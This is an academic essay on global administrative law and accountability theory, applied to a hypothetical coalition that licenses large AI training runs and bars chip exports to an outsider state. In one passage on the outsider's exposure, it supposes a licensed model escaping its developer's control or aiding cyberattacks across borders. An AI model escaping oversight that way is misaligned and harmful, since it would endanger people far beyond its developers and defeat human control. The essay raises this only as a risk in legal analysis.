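# Global administrative law and accountability to those outside an institution, applied to an international AI regime

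## Institutions with power over people outside them

Global administrative law consists of the principles and mechanisms that hold cross-border rule-making bodies to duties of transparency, participation, reason-giving, legality and review. The name came into use only in the 2000s, as Kingsbury and Donaldson record in *Global Administrative Law* (2011), though jurists had been writing about "international administrative law" since the nineteenth century. A parallel literature on accountability, mostly by political scientists and public lawyers, concerns who may demand an answer from the powerful and what should follow if the answer is bad.

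Outsiders are a problem for both literatures. They are the states, groups and people that an institution's power affects but that have no membership or vote in it. Members can vote, withhold money or threaten to leave, but outsiders usually can't do any of these. The problem would be acute if some states agreed on rules for advanced AI while others stayed outside.

### Regimes and their members

Political scientists call a lasting arrangement of this kind an international regime. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner 1982) gives the standard definition of a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which states' expectations converge in some field. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. Norms are standards of behaviour stated as rights and obligations, while rules require or forbid particular acts. Procedures are the prevailing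 practices for making and carrying out collective choices. For Krasner, the principles and norms give a regime its identity, so members can rewrite the rules and keep the same regime, but if they abandon the norms they have either a new regime or none.

A regime is also more than a one-off bargain, because it makes many agreements easier to reach. Its members will sometimes give up a short-term gain because they expect others to do the same later. In the Korean War, both sides observed limits, such as not bombing the enemy's sanctuaries. Krasner cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who did not count these limits as a regime because they rested on each side's short-term calculations and changed when those did.

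According to Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, regimes make agreements easier to reach and enforce, give states better information about one another and make their promises more believable. States build them to gain wealth and security for their own people, and seldom out of sympathy for anyone else. These benefits all go to members, so this explanation gives members no reason to consider outsiders. Susan Strange, as Krasner reports, is more sceptical. She argues that regimes are easily upset whenever bargaining power or perceived interests shift, and that talk of regimes obscures the power relations behind them. If she is right, an outsider with a grievance should focus on the strong states that wrote the rules rather than on the rules themselves.

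*Who Joins the Club?* (Davis, 2025) argues that states write flexible entry rules for international organisations to keep their discretion, and that admission depends more on alignment with powerful states than on technical qualifications. The evidence comes from Davis's longer work, *Discriminatory Clubs*, which covers the membership provisions of more than three hundred organisations. *Members Only*, Genieser's interview with Davis, compares these organisations to golf clubs, which have hidden rules and require a sponsor, and contrasts them with soccer teams, which pick players on performance. A rival left outside an organisation has made no commitments to it, and Carnegie, in *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations*, points to a tension for leading states between keeping rivals out for security reasons and letting them in.

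### How a regime reaches non-members

In principle a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, but Kingsbury and Donaldson's examples show several ways it can affect others. In the most direct, a committee of the UN Security Council lists someone as linked to a terrorist organisation, and that person then faces frozen assets and restrictions on movement. Sometimes the effects come through the officials of one powerful state. Since 2000 the US State Department has issued a yearly report that assesses almost every country's record on human trafficking against standards that broadly track a UN protocol. The United States may impose sanctions based on this report, even on countries that are not parties to the protocol, although the protocol does not specifically authorise this.

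Standards can also spread without being legally binding. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international food-safety body, adopts voluntary standards, but World Trade Organization rules treat national food measures that comply with them as acceptable. Governments therefore have a reason to adopt the standards, and food exporters who want to sell in those countries have to meet them, even if their own governments did not help draft them.

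A regime can also affect outsiders through what it does not regulate. Stewart (2014), in *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance*, observes that many strong global regimes promote trade, investment and production, while those that protect social and environmental interests are limited. Stewart treats these gaps as a form of disregard, meaning the unjustified neglect of interests that global regulation affects. In such cases, no official has made a decision about the people who suffer. The members carry on with an activity that their regime permits, and some of the harm falls on people outside the regime.

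### Three kinds of outsider

If a regime's members refuse a state's application to join, the state can object to the refusal itself, apart from anything the regime does afterwards. It may argue that the members misjudged its record, or that they applied a condition they had waived for a friendly state. Given Davis's findings, the second complaint will often be plausible.

Other states decline to join, and members can reply that these states could have joined. The strength of this reply depends on the terms of entry. A state that stays out to avoid the obligations of membership, while enjoying whatever order the regime provides, has a weak case for more. A state that would have had to open its military sites to inspection by a rival is in a different position, and saying only that it declined leaves out why. Members with wide discretion over entry can also set terms that they expect an unwelcome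 applicant to reject, which makes it harder to distinguish a state that declined from one that was refused.

An institution can also have power over individuals and groups, whether or not their state is a member. Keohane's example is the World Bank, which answers to its rich and powerful shareholders although its policies also affect poor farmers in developing countries. The farmers' governments generally belong to the Bank, but this does little for the farmers if their government has few votes or uses its votes to serve other people's interests. People in non-member states lack even this channel and have to rely on their government to take up their case from outside.

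These differences limit what one can carry over from one case to another. Stewart excludes the neglect of weaker states, arguing that it raises significantly different issues from the neglect of groups and individuals. This seems right, because even a weak state has diplomats and a seat at the United Nations, and it may control something that other states need. A village downstream of a dam has none of these, though it may attract sympathy that no government could. A mechanism that helps the village may therefore do nothing for the state.

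### The five questions

Institutions that outsiders call unaccountable are nearly always accountable to someone. Mashaw (2005), in *Structuring a “Dense Complexity”*, goes further and holds that the charge of "unaccountable bureaucrats" is always false, since officials always answer to someone for something. Keohane likewise argues that the World Bank and the World Trade Organization are accountable to the states that created and fund them, and that the real dispute is over whether they answer to the right people.

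A useful claim about accountability has to specify who answers, to whom, for what, by which standard, and with what sanction. Mashaw also lists a sixth item, the process, while the political scientist Richard Mulgan uses four, combining process, standards and effects into a single "how". The number of items matters little. The process is easiest to choose last, because a court hearing suits some combinations of the other answers and an annual report suits others.

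An official who refuses someone a permit is accountable in two ways. The official answers to the applicant in law for respecting the applicant's legal rights, and a court that finds a breach can annul the refusal and sometimes order compensation. The official also answers to a superior in the ministry for following instructions, and the superior can remake the decision or remove the official. These relationships differ in almost every respect, so the same refusal may be blameless under one but indefensible under the other. People who disagree about whether an institution is accountable often have different relationships in mind.

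Scholars disagree most about whether accountability requires sanctions. Some scholars require only reporting, justification and debate. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), argues that the actor must also face possible consequences, since otherwise being held to account would be no different from merely supplying information. He counts ruinous publicity as a consequence, and he doesn't require the body that asks the questions to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act on it. Even under this broad definition, publishing documents is not accountability, although accountability depends on it. Consultation is not accountability either, because it takes place before there is any conduct to judge.

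*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) adds a condition that is especially hard for outsiders to meet. The account holder has a right to apply standards, judge and sanction, and there must be general recognition of both the standards and each party's authority. Neither force nor hard bargaining therefore counts as accountability. A state that trades a scarce mineral for something it wants limits the other side's power (a negotiation constraint), but does not hold it to account. An outsider's claim is thus likely to fail on the question of to whom the institution is accountable, before anyone has examined its conduct, because the institution does not recognise the outsider as entitled to ask.

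### State N

Suppose that a coalition of states requires developers on its members' territory to get a license before training AI models above a computing threshold. The coalition also bars exports to non-members, including State N, of the advanced chips that such training requires.

This is a regime in Krasner's sense. Its principle is the belief that models trained with more computation can be more dangerous. Its norm is that members owe one another restraint in building such models and in supplying the means to build them. Its rules are the threshold, the licence and the export bar, and its procedures are whatever methods the coalition uses to set the threshold and decide on licences and new members.

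State N has two complaints. The first is denial, because its universities, hospitals and firms cannot buy the chips. The second is exposure, because members go on building powerful models under licence. If one of these models escapes its developer's control, or helps a criminal group attack computer networks, the damage could spread beyond the coalition's borders. Resolving one complaint would not resolve the other. Shipping chips to N would leave the members' models as dangerous as before, and stopping all large training runs would make N safer but still leave it without chips. The five questions also have different answers for each complaint.

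| Question | Denial | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | The coalition that set the export bar, or the member state whose officials apply it | The developer, the member state that hosts it, or the coalition that set the threshold |
| To whom? | State N, or the buyer in N whose order the officials blocked | State N and its residents, with everyone else in the path of the danger |
| For what? | A refusal that has already happened | A permission given to somebody else, and harm that may never come |
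| By which standard? | Like treatment of like cases, or N's need weighed against the risk of misuse | Due care to prevent harm across borders |
| With what sanction? | An order to reconsider, or an exemption | Suspension of the licence beforehand, or compensation afterwards |

Denial looks like an ordinary administrative law matter. A refusal has harmed N and can be reopened, so N can ask for reasons and a fresh decision. International law has precedents for a duty to give reasons. In a 2008 case between Djibouti and France, as Kingsbury and Donaldson relate, the International Court of Justice considered a treaty that required reasons for any refusal of legal assistance. The court held that the refusing state had to give substantive grounds and could not merely cite the clause that permitted refusal. Securities regulators who have signed a common memorandum on sharing information also owe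 one another reasons when they refuse a request. But both duties apply between parties to the same instrument, and N has signed nothing. Such duties also mainly protect the fairness of a process rather than determine who gets what, so N might receive a full hearing and a careful explanation but still be refused chips.

When N is exposed to a risk, there is no refusal to reopen. Before the licence is issued, N needs to know what the members are training and what could go wrong, and to be heard. The nearest model in Kingsbury and Donaldson's survey is a set of articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities, drafted by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law. Under these articles, the states concerned must tell the people likely to be affected about the activity, its risks and the possible harm, and must find out their views.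 The test is the likelihood of harm, which suits an outsider well. But the articles are not a treaty, and information and a hearing do not amount to a sanction. Sanctions may also come too late, because accountability, as Grant and Keohane note, always operates after the fact, though the prospect of a penalty can deter beforehand. A late correction is still worth having when an export licence was wrongly refused, but it may be worth very little after a catastrophe.

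The two remedies can work against each other. Chips sent to N would allow large training runs where the coalition's licences do not apply, which could increase the danger to every other state, members or not. The coalition will presumably defend the export bar on this ground. The argument is serious, but in making it the coalition concedes that such models gravely endanger people far from where developers train them, so it cannot easily tell N that N's exposure is slight.

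It also matters how N came to be outside. If N declined a fair offer of membership, the members can say that it chose to give up the chips. That reply hardly answers an objection about N's exposure to risk, because a state that turns down a club's benefits has not agreed to bear the club's risks.

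## Global administrative law: duties of procedure across borders

State N wants information, a hearing, reasons and a fresh decision. In most countries, people routinely demand these things of tax offices and planning authorities. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) argued in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* that bodies working across borders had begun to face the same demands, and to meet some of them, often enough for lawyers to treat the results as a single field. Their article became the framing statement of a research programme at New York University on global administrative law (GAL).

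### Governance as administration

No government can deal alone with unstable banks, pollution or the movement of refugees, so governments have shifted many regulatory decisions to treaty regimes and informal networks of officials. Treaties rarely settle the details, so committees, secretariats and working groups do, and national governments and courts do not directly control them. Kingsbury and colleagues argue that most national public lawyers would recognise this work as administration: making general rules that rank below a treaty, deciding particular cases, and supervising those who apply the rules.

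They define administrative action as any rule-making or decision-making that is neither treaty-making nor the simple settlement of a dispute between parties. This definition determines which of an outsider's complaints fall within the field. If the coalition writes the export bar into its founding treaty, N's complaint is against the treaty-makers, and GAL was not designed for such complaints. If the treaty instead lets a committee decide which states may receive chips, the committee's decision on N is administrative action and falls within the field.

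Some international lawyers have denied that there is an accountability gap, because global bodies answer to states and governments answer to their voters and courts. Kingsbury and colleagues reply that both links are weaker than this argument assumes. Some global bodies have too much discretion in practice to count as mere agents of states, and national officials who implement a global standard often have little freedom to change it. Even if the lawyers were right, their argument would apply only to people whose state belongs to the body. N's voters can remove their own government, but that government has no seat in the coalition.

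Kingsbury and colleagues define GAL more broadly than as a list of legal duties. Their definition includes principles, mechanisms, practices and the social understandings behind them, if they affect how accountable global bodies are. This breadth makes examples easy to find, but their legal status is hard to establish. They exclude the content of substantive rules from the field.

*Global Governance as Administration* (Kingsbury, Krisch and colleagues, 2005) uses "global" rather than "international" because the field includes informal and private arrangements, and norms that standard accounts of international law leave out. The older name, international administrative law, goes back to the jurist Lorenz von Stein in the 1860s. In the following decades states founded unions to run postal services, telecommunications and navigation, and some could make secondary rules that took effect without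 national ratification. Paul Reinsch, an American lawyer and political scientist, described the unions as technical instruments of state sovereignty and no threat to it.

Kingsbury and Donaldson recount that later writers disagreed about where the law for such bodies should come from. Karl Neumeyer looked to national law, including each country's rules on what effect to give foreign administrative acts. Georges Scelle thought that national officials also acted as agents of an international society, and that administrative law should govern them in that role too. The subject faded from most textbooks after 1945, and the New York scholars set out to revive it.

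### Five types of administration

Kingsbury and colleagues sort global administration by who carries it out. The most familiar type is administration by formal international organisations. The UN refugee agency decides who counts as a refugee and runs camps, and the World Health Organization assesses health risks and issues warnings. Networks of national officials are less formal. The Basel Committee brings central bankers together outside any treaty, and its agreements on bank capital are not legally binding but can be highly effective.

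Hybrid bodies, such as the Codex Alimentarius Commission and ICANN, combine governments with private members. ICANN, which manages internet names and addresses, began as a non-governmental body, but governments gained considerable power in it after reforms in 2002. Purely private bodies also regulate. By 2005, the International Organization for Standardization had adopted more than 13,000 standards for products and processes. National law typically treats private bodies as clubs unless the state has delegated public power to them. "The Emergence of Global Administrative Law" cautiously suggests that the field should still include some private bodies, because there are often no international public institutions to do their work.

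In distributed administration, national agencies carry out the rules of an international regime. State N would probably encounter this type first, since its order for chips would go to the export-control office of a member state. Kingsbury (2020), in *Frontiers of Global Administrative Law in the 2020s*, points out that such agencies are often unreliable agents of the global body because they depend on their own government for money and senior appointments, and on domestic groups for political support. With the most powerful states, the global body may instead act as the state's agent. A promise by the coalition to treat N fairly would therefore be only as reliable as the coalition's control over the office that handles N's orders.

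The type of administration also affects which legal tools are available. Kingsbury and colleagues describe a bottom-up approach, which would extend each country's own administrative law to its officials' international work. Officials would have to give notice of the positions they planned to take abroad, and domestic courts could examine the results. This might work well for networks of regulators, but Kingsbury and colleagues find it hard to see how it could apply to distributed administration by other states. N's parliament can regulate N's officials, but none of them sit in the coalition. A top-down approach would build hearings and review into the global body itself, which powerful states tend to distrust because it reduces their discretion. N therefore depends on either a member state's own law protecting foreign applicants or the coalition agreeing to bind itself.

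### Participation and transparency

A duty of participation requires a body to let those affected by a decision submit their views and relevant information before it decides. Kingsbury and colleagues found versions of this duty between states, between global bodies and states, and between private bodies and individuals. In the *Shrimp/Turtle* case, a trade tribunal faulted the United States for restricting other countries' shrimp exports without hearing them. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, let even non-members comment before it listed them as uncooperative. The World Anti-Doping Code gives accused athletes a hearing. But when the UN Security Council imposed economic sanctions on a country, the people and businesses harmed there had no procedure for being heard beforehand.

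Hearings on general rules were much less common. In the examples that Kingsbury and Donaldson collect, the strength of the duty varies greatly. Members of the World Trade Organization must announce a planned food-safety or technical rule and accept comments from interested parties if the rule is not closely modeled on an international one. ICANN must give notice of policies that would substantially affect third parties, and must let people reply to one another's comments. The convention on trade in endangered species lets observers speak but not vote. A third of the member states present can exclude them, so this arrangement would poorly protect a state that many members distrust.

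Hearings and review both depend on transparency, because people cannot comment usefully on a proposal they have not seen. The World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization all made more of their documents public after critics attacked their secrecy. Kingsbury and colleagues observe that bodies generally take such steps voluntarily. The main exception they give is the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information, which about forty states had ratified by 2011. Human rights law may go further in places. In a 2006 case against Chile, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that individuals may request information held by the state, and that the state must justify a refusal. However, that right applies to a person's own state, and N's residents would be requesting information from another state.

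### Reasons

In domestic law, the full duty to give reasons requires a decision-maker to answer the main arguments that parties or commenters have made. Kingsbury and colleagues found the international practice outside courts and tribunals "relatively thin", partly because global bodies still made few decisions that directly affected particular persons. The anti-doping system requires a written, reasoned decision before it acts against an athlete. A state that wanted the Security Council to freeze someone's assets had to offer some justification, but only within the sanctions committee. Bodies that made general rules did not usually explain them, except where they hoped an explanation would win acceptance.

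Kingsbury and Donaldson see two practical difficulties. The members of a collective body may agree on a decision without agreeing on why, and a reviewer can't easily tell whether the stated reasons were the real ones. Both would arise in N's case. One coalition member may want to deny N chips because it fears misuse, another to protect its own firms, and a third because a powerful ally asked it to. A statement that all of them could sign might mention only the fear of misuse. N would still gain something, because the coalition would have committed itself to a concern that N could try to address, for instance by accepting inspections of its data centres.

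### Review

In a review, a court, tribunal or other body independent of the decision-maker examines a decision. Kingsbury and colleagues call the right to review one of the most widely accepted features of domestic administrative law. They found it in only some global institutions. Athletes can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, and people affected by World Bank projects can complain to its Inspection Panel. But the Security Council had no independent body to check its sanctions, and the UN refugee agency accepted only internal supervision. International administrations in Bosnia, Kosovo and East Timor refused to let individuals challenge their acts before courts or any independent body stronger than an ombudsperson.

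The people with the best access to review were the organisations' own employees. Most international organisations have procedures for staff disputes, and many of these involve independent tribunals. José Bustani, for example, lost the post of Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons after confrontations with the United States over inspections. Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which upheld parts of the complaint in 2003. The tribunal could review even this politically charged dismissal, but only because Bustani had been an employee.

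Immunity is a further obstacle, because international organisations generally cannot be sued in national courts. The law had not balanced this immunity against private interests as it had for foreign states, which courts can hold to their commercial contracts, though there were signs of change. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the German courts refused to hear two workers' employment claim against the European Space Agency. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the refusal, but only after asking whether the workers had a reasonable alternative way to protect their rights. This reasoning gives an organisation a motive to set up its own complaints procedure, since its immunity may be less secure without one.

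### Proportionality and other standards of substance

A body can hear everyone, explain itself fully and still make a harsh or foolish decision. Domestic courts therefore often test the substance of a decision as well as the procedure. The measure must be rationally connected to a legitimate aim and do no more harm than the aim justifies, and officials must not choose a restrictive means where a milder one would work. Many systems also require officials to respect expectations they have created. Kingsbury and colleagues found such tests well developed in human rights and trade law, but little used in many other areas.

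A case in Kingsbury's 2020 paper shows how demanding these tests can be. A 2011 rule of the world athletics federation excluded women with naturally high testosterone from women's events, and in 2014 the Indian authorities used it to exclude the sprinter Dutee Chand. In 2015 the Court of Arbitration for Sport found that the rule discriminated between groups of women, so the federation had to justify it. The court held that the federation had too little evidence of how large an advantage these athletes gained from higher testosterone, and suspended the rule for two years. In 2018 the federation issued a narrower rule that did not cover Chand's distances. The runner Caster Semenya challenged it, and in 2019 another panel upheld it by a majority, though the panel had doubts about the evidence for some of the races.

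Kingsbury is puzzled that the panels tested the evidence so closely but paid very little attention to how the federation had made its rules. The federation seems to have held no formal round of notice and comment. An institution can evidently accept strict review while offering little participation, so outsiders need to know which of the four duties they are getting. A proportionality test would probably help N most with its complaint of denial. Unlike a hearing alone, it would require the coalition to show that barring sales to N's hospitals reduced some danger, and that a milder measure, such as a cap on the size of orders, would not be enough.

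### Security and other grounds for lower standards

A coalition that controls advanced chips will say that its work concerns security, and GAL's proponents have never claimed that their principles apply equally everywhere. Domestic law commonly sets lower standards for national security and for central banks. Kingsbury and colleagues ask how far global bodies should copy these exceptions, but say only that the question needs careful thought. They note that the Security Council's sanctions regime had minimal standards but had not been able to dismiss demands for stronger ones. The foreword to the 2005 symposium lists the protection of security information, commercial confidentiality and effective negotiation among the principles developing alongside openness. All three could apply to a coalition that licenses the training of AI models.

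In 2020 Kingsbury argued that the case for GAL procedures depends on what a regime is for. Some regimes only need everyone to follow the same technical standard. Once they have one, nobody gains much by departing from it, and formal hearings may just waste time. The case for GAL procedures is much stronger when a regime asks members to accept burdens that each would prefer to avoid, or imposes serious losses on particular people. But the procedures also cause expense and delay, and in security matters transparency may defeat the purpose of the regime. The export bar imposes a serious loss on N, which is a reason for full procedure, but it also operates in a field where openness can be dangerous.

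The security argument is strongest against the duty to publish, because details of how the coalition detects smuggling would help smugglers. It is weaker against giving N an outline of reasons in confidence, and weaker still against listening to N, which requires the coalition to reveal only what it is considering. The need for secrecy therefore does not justify an exception that releases the coalition from all of its duties.

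### Three aims, and who benefits from each

Kingsbury and colleagues distinguish three purposes that GAL might serve and relate them to three kinds of international order. In a pluralist order, states cooperate only where they agree, leave major conflicts of values unresolved, and usually implement decisions themselves. In a solidarist order, states share enough values to uphold common decisions even against their short-term interests. A cosmopolitan order depends less on bargains between states and also draws on private bodies, markets and civil society. Kingsbury and colleagues describe the International Criminal Court as a solidarist project, the governance of sport as mainly cosmopolitan, and arms control and disarmament as "traditionally highly pluralist fields". An AI regime built on export bans and mutual suspicion would presumably resemble arms control, so the purposes that suit a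 pluralist order matter most for N.

The least demanding aim is accountability within a regime. It takes the regime as given and requires only that each part do its job and obey the regime's own law. Member states want to know that a secretariat stays within its mandate, and headquarters wants to know that field staff follow instructions. This aim suits a pluralist order well because it requires no agreement on values. But it gives outsiders no claim of their own, since they neither give the instructions nor carry them out. If the members instruct their committee to ignore N, the committee meets this standard by doing so.

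Outsiders may still benefit incidentally. Kingsbury (2009), in *The Concept of 'Law' in Global Administrative Law*, notes that those who delegate power often find it useful to let third parties check the agent against the delegators' criteria. The World Bank's board can learn from villagers' complaints whether staff follow the Bank's policies. A coalition might similarly welcome reports from N that a member was licensing models above the threshold. But N would then be an informant for the members, who could stop listening whenever its reports became unwelcome.

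GAL might also protect rights. The usual argument concerns individuals and holds that an official who must hear someone before taking away a licence or freezing an account should have the same duty whether they work for a government or an international body. This depends on a commitment to individual rights that a pluralist order may lack, and some states would resent it as interference. Another version protects the rights of states. Administrative law would ensure, among other things, that global bodies and foreign regulators do not overstep their powers towards "third states", meaning states outside the arrangement. Kingsbury and colleagues cite *Shrimp/Turtle* and the Financial Action Task Force's consultations with non-members as possible examples. They think this approach is rather limited but well suited to a pluralist order, in which states keep rights against one another because they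 disagree about so much else.

This part of the programme reaches State N without requiring the coalition to share N's values or admit it as a member, but it protects only rights a state already has. N plausibly has a right not to have the coalition's officials govern conduct on its territory. Its right to buy another state's chips is much less clear, so its complaint of denial may need support from another rule, such as a trade treaty. Kingsbury and colleagues allow that people affected only indirectly by a decision might also hold rights, and N could try to rely on this to complain of exposure when a member licenses a dangerous training run.

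The most ambitious aim is democracy. Domestic administrative law helps keep officials within the statutes that parliament has passed, and in many countries it lets the public take part in rule-making. Kingsbury and colleagues doubt that this can be reproduced globally. There is no world legislature whose statutes a court could enforce, no agreement on democratic standards, and no convincing account of who the relevant public would be. They also discuss Anne-Marie Slaughter's proposal to rely on networks of national officials, each accountable to the public at home. But the public in a state with no official in the network would have no one to hold to account. Kingsbury and colleagues suggest that it may be better to set democracy aside for now and work on control of abuses, rights and the rule of law.

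### Whether GAL is law

N can insist on a hearing as of right only if that right has a legal source. Treaties seldom deal with administrative procedure, and those that do usually bind states, not the bodies that states create. Customary law grows mainly out of what states do, so the practices of committees and private standard-setters do not fully count. General principles of law have had only a small role, mostly on matters where legal systems around the world already agree. Kingsbury and colleagues accept that these sources probably can't explain all the practice they describe.

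Existing treaty law offers one way to fill the gap. The European Convention on Human Rights does not bind most international organisations, but the European Court of Human Rights requires states to ensure that the organisations they give powers to protect rights to an equivalent standard. Wider use of this approach would provide a minimum level of protection, but it would help little with private bodies, whose powers often do not come from a state.

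Kingsbury (2006), in *A New Jus Gentium*, draws instead on the old distinction between *jus inter gentes* and *jus gentium*. The first is law between states and rests on their agreement. The second is wider, and could include norms that develop among agencies, firms and organisations, much as merchants have developed commercial law through their own practice. Kingsbury offers it as a source of principles for particular cases and does not claim a general theory. The 2005 article had already identified the difficulty of deciding whose practice counts. The strict test for general principles exists partly to stop one group of states from imposing its law on the rest. A looser test would let N cite the practice of other bodies against the coalition, but it would also let the coalition cite its own practice against N.

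A rival, more conventional project centres on public authority. *Developing the Publicness of Public International Law*, by von Bogdandy, Dann and Goldmann, introduces this public-law approach to global governance. As Kingsbury and Donaldson explain the reasoning, power that comes from states carries public-law duties wherever it goes. The approach would cover a coalition of governments quite well, but it fits less well with a private laboratory or standards body that acts on its own account.

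Kingsbury's 2009 article is the fullest attempt to explain why GAL should be called law. It starts from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's view that a legal system exists where officials share a test of which rules count as law (a "rule of recognition") and feel bound by the rules that pass it. Kingsbury concedes that GAL as a whole has no such test, and no great charters or celebrated courts. Particular sectors, such as sport or banking, may have their own tests.

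Kingsbury adds to this a requirement called publicness. In a modern democracy, law is presented as made by the whole society and as dealing with matters of concern to the society as such. A body that claims to make law, or wants its output treated like law, can therefore be judged by the standards of public law. Kingsbury's indicative list of these standards contains legality, rationality, proportionality, the rule of law and some basic human rights.

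Publicness matters mainly because it influences how much weight one institution gives to another's decisions. National courts and regulators constantly have to decide how seriously to take standards issued by foreign or international bodies. According to Kingsbury, the way the body behaved matters more when its formal authority is weak, when others resist it, and when its decisions seriously affect individuals. A coalition with no founding treaty would thus have particular reason to act fairly if it wanted courts and regulators elsewhere to respect its safety standards. N could therefore urge undecided states to disregard any standard that the coalition set without hearing those it affects.

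However, Kingsbury applies publicness to public entities and not to any identifiable global public, so it does not settle which society must be able to see itself as the author of the rules. The coalition could consult its own citizens at length and publish everything to them, yet still exclude N's people from the relevant public.

The legal theorist Alexander Somek made a more basic objection in a reply that Kingsbury's 2020 paper quotes. He argued that much of the practice is too far from any deliberate use of legal procedure to count as a legal process. In his view, GAL scholars describe bodies whose acts bind nobody as though administrative law governed them, when one could equally say that the bodies are just doing what they are free to do. For example, a standard-setter might post a draft and invite comments. This may be evidence of an emerging duty on Kingsbury's view, but on Somek's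 it may be just good management, which the standard-setter could stop the next year without breaking any rule.

Kingsbury replies that theory probably can't resolve the dispute, because the answer depends partly on how institutions behave. The philosopher Liam Murphy, whom Kingsbury also quotes, says the label matters because calling a set of norms law means saying that it would be right to enforce them, where that is feasible. Without that claim, he says, GAL would amount to ethics for international organisations. Paul Craig, a British public lawyer, accepts that GAL can be law but denies that Kingsbury's account is still positivist, since it makes a norm's legal status depend partly on its content.

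Judging by the 2005 survey, Somek's description fits many of the practices, including most of the disclosure and nearly all of the consultation on general rules. It does not fit duties that rest on a treaty, such as those in trade agreements and the Aarhus Convention, or the rulings of tribunals whose jurisdiction the parties have accepted. N would be unwise to treat the two groups alike, because it can demand performance of a treaty duty if it is a party to the treaty, but it can only request a voluntary practice by pointing to what other bodies do.

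### The programme since 2015

Conditions favored such ideas when Kingsbury and colleagues were writing. According to Kingsbury's 2020 account, GAL spread between about 1990 and 2015 because international institutions had multiplied after the Cold War, because sanctions after the September 2001 attacks targeted named individuals, and because trade and financial bodies needed to answer their critics. North American and European governments dominated many of these institutions and were used to such procedures at home. Some bodies adopted them under pressure. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich states, opened up parts of its work after its proposed investment agreement collapsed amid protest in the late 1990s.

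Conditions for GAL worsened from about 2015. Few national leaders would defend "global governance" in public, the United States withdrew from several agreements and obstructed appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, and governments largely stopped creating major new institutions. Existing bodies mostly survived and kept their procedures. Kingsbury expected private regulation to grow, since governments were blocking one another elsewhere, and thought GAL would remain important there. Civil society groups had become less enthusiastic. Some in Europe that had once been keen supporters now saw rights of comment in trade agreements as a licence for business to lobby.

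Kingsbury also admits that GAL scholars had made only limited progress with forms of power that do not look like regulation, such as rankings, lists, forecasting models, recommended practices and algorithms. An AI regime could easily use these. If the coalition published a score for each country's safety practices and chip-makers then declined to sell to low scorers, N would lose its supply of chips even though no official had refused it anything. N would have difficulty identifying a decision to request reasons for.

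In Kingsbury's view, much depends on whether states go on governing through institutions or turn to one-off deals. The 2005 article reports a hypothesis by the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti that powerful states resist GAL mechanisms unless they expect to gain from them, and a state that can get what it wants by bargaining has little to gain. Weaker states have the opposite interest, and Kingsbury suggests that they may pursue institutions to avoid facing a stronger partner alone. The difference matters considerably for N, because duties of procedure can attach to a coalition with a secretariat, a committee and written criteria. If the coalition's members instead decide deal by deal who gets chips, N faces only a negotiation constraint and has to offer something in return.

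## Seven ways to hold power to account, and which deserve the name

A hard bargain, a public hearing and a court judgment can each restrain a powerful institution. People often call all three accountability, but scholars disagree about whether they should. The question matters to outsiders because a broader definition makes it easier for an institution to claim that it already answers to them. The dispute starts from Grant and Keohane's classification of seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics.

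### Accountability and other limits on power

Grant and Keohane treat accountability as only one way to limit abuses of power. An actor may abuse power by acting beyond its authority, or by making a decision that the account holder judges unwise or unjust. The account holder needs information to detect either kind of abuse and sanctions to penalise it. Their definition of accountability also requires general recognition, which many other limits on the powerful lack.

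Coercion and bargaining are the clearest examples. Under the old European balance of power, no one had authority over a state that broke a treaty, so the injured state had to assert its rights with its own strength. When two nineteenth-century governments negotiated over tariffs, each constrained the other, but neither had taken on obligations in a multilateral institution beforehand, so neither had a breach to answer for.

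Checks and balances are closer to accountability. They require institutions with different interests to agree before a decision takes effect. The American president's veto over legislation is a check, while Congress's power of impeachment is a form of accountability, because it concerns what an official has already done. For someone exposed to a serious danger, a check may be more useful than accountability. If coalition members needed State N's consent before licensing a dangerous training run, N could prevent the harm, although in Grant and Keohane's terms it would not be holding anyone to account. But world politics has almost no formal checks of this kind. Coercion and the need for agreement remain, but they do little to restrain strong states and follow no general rule.

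An account holder also needs some power of its own. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (Keohane 2003) describes accountability as a relationship in which one actor claims a right to influence another and actually has that influence. Stalin was nominally an agent of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, but a member who demanded an account from him would probably have been killed. N could fall short by controlling something the coalition needs without having a recognised right to an answer, or by having a recognised right that the coalition can safely ignore.

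### Delegation and participation

People who agree that an institution should be accountable may still disagree about who is entitled to judge it. Grant and Keohane trace this disagreement to two views of what makes power legitimate.

On the participation model, the powerful answer to the people their decisions affect. The argument is that each person knows their own interests best and cares about them most, so people should decide for themselves where they can and have an equal say where a decision has to be collective. On the delegation model, the powerful answer to those who gave them their power. Consent turns raw power into authority, and people give it for a purpose, so an official who exceeds the powers of the office or uses them for another purpose betrays their trust.

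Both models have a strict and a loose version, depending on how much discretion officials have. In direct democracy, officials do what the affected people have instructed them to do. Under populism, a leader decides and the people then approve or reject the results. In the delegation model, an agent is supposed to do whatever the principal wants, so any departure is a failure. A trustee instead has to perform the duties of an office, and may defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within the office's powers and served the office's purpose. Judges are the clearest case, since their duties include resisting the government that appointed them when its wishes conflict with the law.

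The trustee version gives outsiders grounds for complaint. The charters of international organisations usually state their purposes in broad terms, and these purposes can change. The World Bank's founders mainly intended it for post-war reconstruction, but by 2003 the Bank described reducing poverty as the goal of all its work. If the AI coalition's charter committed its secretariat to protecting humanity from dangerous models, N could argue that officials who ignored risks to N were neglecting their duty. N could not enforce that duty, because under the delegation model only the members may judge the trustee. But the members would find this complaint harder to dismiss than one that the secretariat had disobeyed N.

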